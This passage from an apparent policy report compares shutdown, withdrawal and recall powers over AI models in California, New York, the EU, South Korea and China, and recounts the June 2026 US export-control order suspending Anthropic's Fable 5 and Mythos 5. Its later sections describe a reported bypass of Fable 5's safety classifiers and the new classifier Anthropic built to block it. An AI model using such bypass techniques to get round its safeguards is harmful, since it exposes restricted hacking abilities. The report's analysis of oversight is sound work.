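Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Her concern fits the April wording better than the later versions, which did not require a developer to disable copies on other people's computers. Her concern does apply to programmers who build on a hosted model, but the model's developer can cut off their access whether or not a law requires that capability.

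Supporters stressed that the duty was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) noted that it covered only models that remained under the developer's control and so exempted most open-source models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, thought the June exception only spelled out what the bill had always meant. But he also thought it undermined the bill's purpose, because a published model cannot be shut down and so cannot meet the safety need behind the clause, yet the bill excused its developer from trying.

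Mowshowitz's criticism is correct about the shutdown clause. A developer could have reduced its duty by publishing the weights, and it would not have breached the clause if it then couldn't stop the copies. Another part of the bill limited this incentive by prohibiting a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Derivatives included copies outside the developer's control, so a company might still have broken the law by publishing a very dangerous model.

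The clause also required much less preparation than O'Brien and colleagues had recommended. A developer with a single switch that stopped everything could have complied, even if it could not cut off one customer or disable one function.

### Critical infrastructure and the decision to stop

The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. If a power company used Heron to balance the electricity grid, the developer would have had to consider what would happen when Heron stopped. But the bill did not require the developer to warn the power company, give it time to prepare or arrange a fallback.

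The developer also had to publish a redacted safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. Under earlier drafts, the protocol had to describe the conditions that would "require" one. The final wording sounds slightly weaker, but the developer had to implement its protocol as written, so a clear promise to shut down in certain circumstances would have been hard to ignore.

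The bill gave no official the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction, which might have required the developer to stop a model. But this remedy was available only for a violation, and a developer could have complied with every duty in the bill while still operating a dangerous model.

### The duty on computing clusters

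SB 1047 also required companies that operate large groups of connected computers to have a shutdown capability. The requirement applied to clusters capable, in theory, of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed, the 10²⁶ calculations that helped define a covered model would take about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator had to identify the customer, ask about its plans and be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

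This could have applied to some copies that the developer's duty did not cover. If a criminal group rented a large cluster to run a modified copy of Heron, the cluster's operator would have had to be able to stop it, even though Heron's developer could not. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested a similar role for cloud companies, because most large-scale use of AI takes place in their data centres. They also proposed a direct line for law enforcement to alert those companies.

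The bill left a gap for smaller operations, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A customer could have run a downloaded copy on rented machines without using enough computing power to trigger the duty. The bill also did not specify when an operator had to use its shutdown capability.

### Proof and penalties

The developer had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a covered model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and then every year while the model remained available. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. In the June draft, the certification was under penalty of perjury, but the California Legislature dropped the perjury provision from the final version.

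The signatory had to describe how they had verified compliance, including which documents they reviewed and which tests and outside parties they relied on. That description might have exposed a review as superficial as Knight Capital's.

Annual compliance audits by an independent auditor would also have begun in 2026, two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed. The auditor would have had access to confidential material and reported any failures, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit would have covered the shutdown capability and the developer's other duties, but the bill did not require a shutdown drill. California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue detailed auditing rules by January 2027, and those rules could have required a drill.

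If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. A developer that lacked a shutdown capability but caused no harm or imminent threat would not have owed this penalty, though a court could have ordered it to build one. Cluster operators could have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

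The developer's duties did not apply to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract had required a version of Heron that nobody outside the Pentagon could switch off, the contract would probably have prevailed.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied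 strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not cite the shutdown clause as a reason for his veto. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols. The veto ended the proposal but left it unclear whether he objected to a shutdown duty as such. California returned to the idea in recommendations published in November 2026.

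### What later state laws require instead

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must normally report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

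SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. This requirement obliges a developer to take a model offline only in circumstances where it has committed to do so in its framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to leave that commitment out.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act does not require them to be able to shut down or withdraw a model, so the state could learn of an incident within three days from a developer that has no way to stop the model.

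## Withdrawal and recall powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further than the Californian and New York laws by letting authorities order a company to withdraw or recall an AI product. It follows the pattern of older EU product safety law. A provider, meaning a company that develops a product and markets it under its own name, must meet the Act's requirements and deal with any product that fails to meet them.

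The Act treats models and systems separately. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, a medical assistant built on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is a system. The Act's rules on stopping systems are much more detailed than its rules on stopping models.

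### Two definitions written for systems

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the definitions of recall and withdrawal introduced earlier. Both cover "any measure aiming to" achieve the intended result. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and withdrawal to those still in the supply chain. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so the term covers a clinic but not a hobbyist at home.

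The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" suit physical goods better than online services. "Making available on the market" includes supplying a system for use, whether paid or free. A provider that keeps answering its customers' requests is arguably still supplying the system, so a withdrawal might cut off existing customers as well as new ones. To be sure that existing customers are cut off, an authority could also ask for a recall.

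Both definitions mention only systems, but the Act also lets the Commission ask for the withdrawal or recall of a model. The Act does not define either term for models.

### High-risk systems

The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

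Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The provider must give them this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a program that ranks job applications will presumably need less extensive measures than one that guides a surgical robot. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to take.

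The stop function is for the people using the system. A hospital could halt its own diagnostic software, but the article does not require a switch that would let the provider or an authority stop the same software in every hospital.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties apply without an official order. The provider can choose the remedy, so it need not recall a product if a software update can fix the fault.

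Article 20 applies only when a system breaches the Act. Article 82 also allows national authorities to demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

### Orders from national authorities and the AI Office

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. If, for example, one of them suspects that an app manipulates children in a way the Act bans, it must evaluate the app under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the app within a period it sets, up to 15 working days. The company must then take corrective action throughout the EU.

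If the company does not act in time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the app in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states and pass on the company's arguments. If nobody objects within three months, or within 30 days if the breach concerns a banned practice, the measure counts as justified and the other national authorities must also take restrictive measures.

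Software can cause harm in far less than fifteen working days, as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading showed, but this is the maximum and the authority can set a shorter deadline. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also gives authorities some power over intermediaries. If there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, they can require content to be removed from a website, and if that fails, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

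In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. It has the powers of a national authority, including withdrawal and recall, but must notify a country's authority before withdrawing or recalling a system there.

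The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores a corrective order. The company must describe what it has done to comply, and the AI Office can check this by inspecting its premises or ordering access to the system. Under the 2019 regulation, corrective action can include making a product inoperable or setting conditions that a company must meet before offering it. The AI Office could perhaps use such conditions to require a shutdown capability for a particular chatbot, but only after finding a breach.

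### What applies and what the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to sensitive uses in August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed both dates, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 79: national orders over banned practices and transparency breaches | 2 August 2026 |
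| AI Office powers over the systems it supervises | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 93 and 101: measures and fines for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| New ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 20, for sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 20, for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

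Authorities can already use the Article 79 procedure. A recital, or explanatory passage, reproduced by Springlex limits it to high-risk systems, banned systems and breaches of the transparency rules. Systems cannot breach the high-risk requirements until those requirements apply, so for now authorities can use the procedure mainly for the other two.

Even after 2027, the high-risk rules will cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could sell a recruitment program in 2026 and keep selling the same version for years without being subject to Article 20.

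### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a recall without completing an evaluation, which might matter in an emergency. The Commission would still have to show that such a severe measure was necessary and appropriate.

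In an ordinary case, the Commission would probably begin by asking for documents under Article 91. It could then evaluate the model under Article 92, with help from independent experts and access to the model through an API or to its source code. According to CMS, a draft implementing regulation would also let the Commission demand access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has consulted on the draft. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help inspectors find where a provider's own copies are running, which they would need to know to verify a shutdown.

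Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, unlike the rules for systems. If a provider refuses to recall a model, the Act does not provide for the Commission to recall it, whereas a national authority must try to recall a system in that situation.

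Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights in the 2019 regulation, under which an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the provider afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

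Recital 169 states that the Court can review all Commission decisions under the Act. A provider could presumably also challenge a recall request, because ignoring one can lead to a fine. However, Article 93 uses the word "decision" only for making commitments binding. Under general EU law, a legal challenge does not suspend a measure unless the Court orders the suspension.

By December 2026 there was no public sign that the European Commission or a national authority had used the Act to withdraw or recall a model or system. The powers over models had existed for only four months, and the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". A provider might also withdraw a model during such talks without the public learning that the Commission had asked.

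### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to help companies meet their duties under the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it. Meta, a leading publisher of open-weight models, refused to sign.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to go ahead with developing, offering or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or are likely to soon become unacceptable, a signatory must hold the model back, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The signatory must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

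The promise covers models already in use, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 did not do explicitly. But the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework. Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act, but the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### A capability the Act presupposes

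The Act does not expressly require the provider of a general-purpose model to have a shutdown capability before release. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The power to request a recall presupposes that the provider can respond effectively, but no article requires the provider to build, test or demonstrate a way to do so.

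The duty to reduce systemic risks arguably implies a duty to be able to disable a model, since a company that cannot stop a dangerous hosted model has hardly reduced its risks. This reading is plausible for hosted models, where that ability is easy to provide. It is harder to apply to open weights, because a duty to be able to disable every copy would effectively forbid publication, and the Act expressly provides for open-source models. A court might also hesitate to infer an unwritten duty for models because EU lawmakers wrote an explicit stop function into Article 14, and the Commission wrote an explicit kill function into its rules for trading firms.

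The Commission could still ask an individual provider for a shutdown capability to reduce a systemic risk identified in an evaluation. A provider could also offer during a structured dialogue to build one, and the Commission could make that promise binding. Either would create a duty for only that provider, probably after its model was already in use.

### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

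Suppose Heron's developer publishes its weights, intruders use the model to attack hospitals, and the Commission asks the developer to recall it. The developer can close its download page and API, ask hosting sites to remove copies, end licences where their terms allow, and tell known users to delete the file, but it cannot disable copies that others already hold.

Article 93 applies only to providers, so the request would not bind anyone else who has Heron:

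- A site that hosts the file is probably not a "distributor" under the Act, because the definition covers businesses that make systems available, and the file contains only a model.
- A company that has built Heron into a product is the provider of that product. An authority can order it to withdraw the product, but only under the rules for systems, which generally means that the product itself must break the Act.
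- A company that has retrained Heron heavily may count as the provider of a new model, and the Commission could send it a separate request.
- A person who runs Heron at home for private purposes is not even a deployer.

How much the developer must achieve depends on the phrase "any measure aiming to", which defines a recall by its purpose. Similarly, a carmaker that writes to every owner has recalled a car even if some owners never bring theirs in. On this reading, the developer complies by taking the steps available to it, even if some copies remain in use. A notice buried on its website would be harder to defend as a measure aimed at disabling the system. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by listing the steps it expects.

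Because the definition was written for systems, a court could interpret "recall" more strictly for models. The developer would then point out that Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent failures, and that nobody could have disabled every copy. The Commission might answer that publishing the weights without any means of recalling them was itself negligent. The Act does not settle whether the inability to recall a model counts against a developer that caused it. It also does not specify who must prove that a recall is impossible, whereas EU data protection law expressly places some burdens of proof on companies.

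The Commission would probably have a better case against the original decision to publish the weights. If the developer had reason to think Heron was dangerous and released them anyway, it may have broken its duty to reduce systemic risks, and the maximum fine is the same. A fine could deter other developers but would not stop the attacks on the hospitals. The release date also matters, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

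The Omnibus addresses open release more directly in its new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. This resembles a capability condition, since the provider must have the safeguards before it puts the system on the market, but the safeguards need not include a way to shut the system down.

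According to a recital, corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider distributes it, including through open-source release. A developer that releases an image generator as open source may therefore have to do less about later misuse than a company that runs one through a website, but the developer would still have needed adequate safeguards at the time of release.

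### South Korea and China

South Korea and China also have laws that allow officials to stop some AI services. Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Such an order would take a model offline only if offering the model was itself the violation. China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The provider must also restrict, suspend or end service to users who break the law. Article 21 lets regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses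 to correct a violation or the case is serious. For services from abroad that break the rules, Article 20 requires the internet regulator to notify other bodies to take technical measures, which can include blocking access. These powers suit a hosted chatbot much better than a downloaded model. None of these articles requires a provider to prove in advance that it can shut its model down.

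## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Unlike the EU's AI Act, no US federal statute lets officials ask for the recall of an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government achieved much the same result with export-control law, which governs what Americans may send or disclose to foreigners. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic said it could not tell foreigners from Americans quickly enough, and it switched both models off for everyone.

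### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block the model from helping with apparent hacking.

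Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval to release the model, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. *License to model* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, places the 90-minute deadline in the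 written directive, but the reports from that week place it in the phone call.

Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers and leaving its other models running. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to *The Fable Fiasco*, an article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order.

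A company that decides to comply can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in less than seven hours. The shutdown also covered the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic later had to restore access separately. Anthropic could withdraw the models this way only because it had not published their weights.

### A licence requirement in place of a shutdown order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's central demand was that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). His letter did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down, but the licence requirement applied until further notice and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

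Under the export rules, a foreign person is either an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. A French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa was therefore covered, even if she worked for Anthropic, but a colleague with a green card was not.

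Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to tell a single company, in private, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

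Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter cited that risk without giving the facts behind it or explaining what those services could do with the models. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

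The main legal doubt is whether answering a user's question exports anything. Users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights. BIS has published three advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

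The department's best reply might be that access can reveal the technology itself. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

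Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the models' answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the case that if officials believed a bypass was giving foreigners access to hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the access first and settle the technical merits later.

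The licence requirement stayed in force until BIS changed or withdrew it, though Anthropic could apply for licences through a BIS website, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). BIS did not formally consult other departments before sending the letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

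Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to vacate the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the main target of the suit.

The letter's wording is public because journalists obtained it. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for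 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had done the evaluation, but he did not say what it had found.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, gave the government's side in a post the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to the post, as reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the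 flaw.

If that description of the bypass is right, the concern was serious, because anyone with a Fable 5 account might have obtained abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. An unnamed senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. Some Democrats were also worried, including Senator Mark Kelly, who said he agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

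Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

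These tests, which Anthropic ran itself, suggest that the reported examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The same technique could still have unlocked something worse. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, and the government has published no example of one. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is in tension with Kessler's reliance on CAISI, though it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' opinion.

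The order may also have had reasons beyond the bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Critics suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls.

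The two sides also disagree about Friday's conversations. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, received no details in the first call and had executives in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sides describe a request to take Fable 5 down, but the model was still running when the letter arrived more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call. Anthropic acted that evening, once it had a binding order. It may have had good reason to wait, since by its account nobody had explained the threat, but the delay fits Vermeer's doubt that a company will readily use its own switch.

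### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it shut the models down worldwide because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A developer with this technical limitation can stop a model only for everyone at once. R Street went further and called compliance "completely impossible", but Anthropic had claimed only that it lacked a reliable check it could use immediately.

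To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would first have needed to know their nationality, which it did not ask for when they registered. An IP address gives a user's approximate location, which the user can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). Even a correct location would not have shown whether the order covered someone, because it applied to a Canadian visiting Chicago but not to an American living in Paris.

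Individual users would therefore have had to prove their status. A US passport would have been enough. A driving licence generally would not, because most states' licences do not show citizenship and foreigners on visas can get them, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out. Permanent residents would have needed another document, such as a green card.

Business customers would have been harder to sort. Suppose an American software company uses one API key for a product with 10,000 users. Anthropic sees the requests but does not know who typed them, so it would have had to rely on the company to check its staff and users. Cloud resellers would have had to do the same with their customers. Anthropic's employees were probably the easiest group to sort, since an employer normally knows who needs a visa. But Rozenshtein notes that some of those excluded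 might have been the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic could have taken a slower route, shutting the models down for everyone on 12 June and then readmitting people as they proved their status. It already had part of the system this would have required, because in April it had announced identity checks through an outside company, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes users showing a government-issued photo ID, which can be a passport, and possibly taking a live selfie. But Anthropic used the process for only "a few use cases", and one of its engineers said it had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. Extending it to a mass-market product would have taken time, and Anthropic still could not have seen who was using the models through its business customers.

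The claim therefore explains the evening of 12 June convincingly, but it explains the following 18 days less well. During that time, Anthropic could probably have restored access for some Americans by checking their passports. It may reasonably have preferred to get the order lifted rather than build a passport check over what it called a misunderstanding, but that would have been a choice about priorities as much as a technical limit.

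There is no public sign that a court, an official or an independent expert tested Anthropic's claim that it could not sort users. None of the twelve questions from Congress was about it. The officials who publicly criticised Anthropic objected to how it had handled the bypass. They had little reason to dispute the claim, because the total shutdown cut off every foreigner the order covered. The case therefore did not settle who would have had to prove that selective compliance was impossible.

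Anthropic contributed to this inability by never collecting its users' nationality. But few consumer services do, and before 12 June Anthropic had little reason to expect the law to require it for a chatbot. Developers would have a weaker excuse after a second such order.

### How the models came back

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions on the list. Anthropic had to check only whether an organisation was on the list, not the citizenship of each employee. The arrangement shows that access can be limited by organisation when a model has few customers, but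 it does not show that Anthropic could have sorted Fable 5's users by nationality.

Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Lutnick cited BIS's assessment of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, and the three cloud platforms were to follow. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

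Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them. It began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Bypasses would be rated on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find them. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing,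 and computing power for joint research.

Nothing in this list checks a user's nationality, and Anthropic had no immediate need for such a check once the department withdrew the licence requirement. If the government reissued the order with immediate effect, Anthropic would probably have to shut the model down for everyone again.

### The effect on customers

Customers had used Fable 5 for three days when they lost access to it for about 18 days. Few businesses could have come to depend on it that quickly, even though Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". They could also switch to Opus 4.8 during the interruption. Like the withdrawals of Tay and Galactica, this was therefore only a mild test of withdrawing a deployed AI system.

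Legion, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, said it suffered more than most. In its complaint, it claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and calls the model "integral" to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechSpot reported the company's claim that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive. These are a plaintiff's assertions about a product that had been on sale for three days, though a small company might well have rebuilt its service around the new model at launch. Security experts argued in the open letter that the order had also deprived defenders of the best available models.

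Law firms advised companies to keep a fallback, much as O'Brien and colleagues had in 2023. Steptoe warned companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every tool that could call the suspended models, including software that automatically adopts the newest version, and to disable or redirect it. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which model replaced it, and to check that suppliers were not still sending requests to the suspended models. It added that switching models might require a company to review again how it handles its data and what it has promised customers.

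Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider identifying which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, directly or through other software. An American firm that gave a visiting foreign engineer access to a controlled model might itself be making a deemed export. Steptoe observed that, taken to its logical extreme, this would lead global firms to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship rather than by job.

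Other AI companies could face similar orders. The President had set up a voluntary process for new models by executive order on 2 June, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. According to R Street, the executive order rules out any mandatory licence for advanced models, yet ten days later Anthropic needed one to serve foreigners. Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic also said it supported a power to block unsafe models if a statute made the process transparent and fair. Members of Congress began introducing shutdown bills in July.

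## Federal shutdown bills in the United States from July 2026

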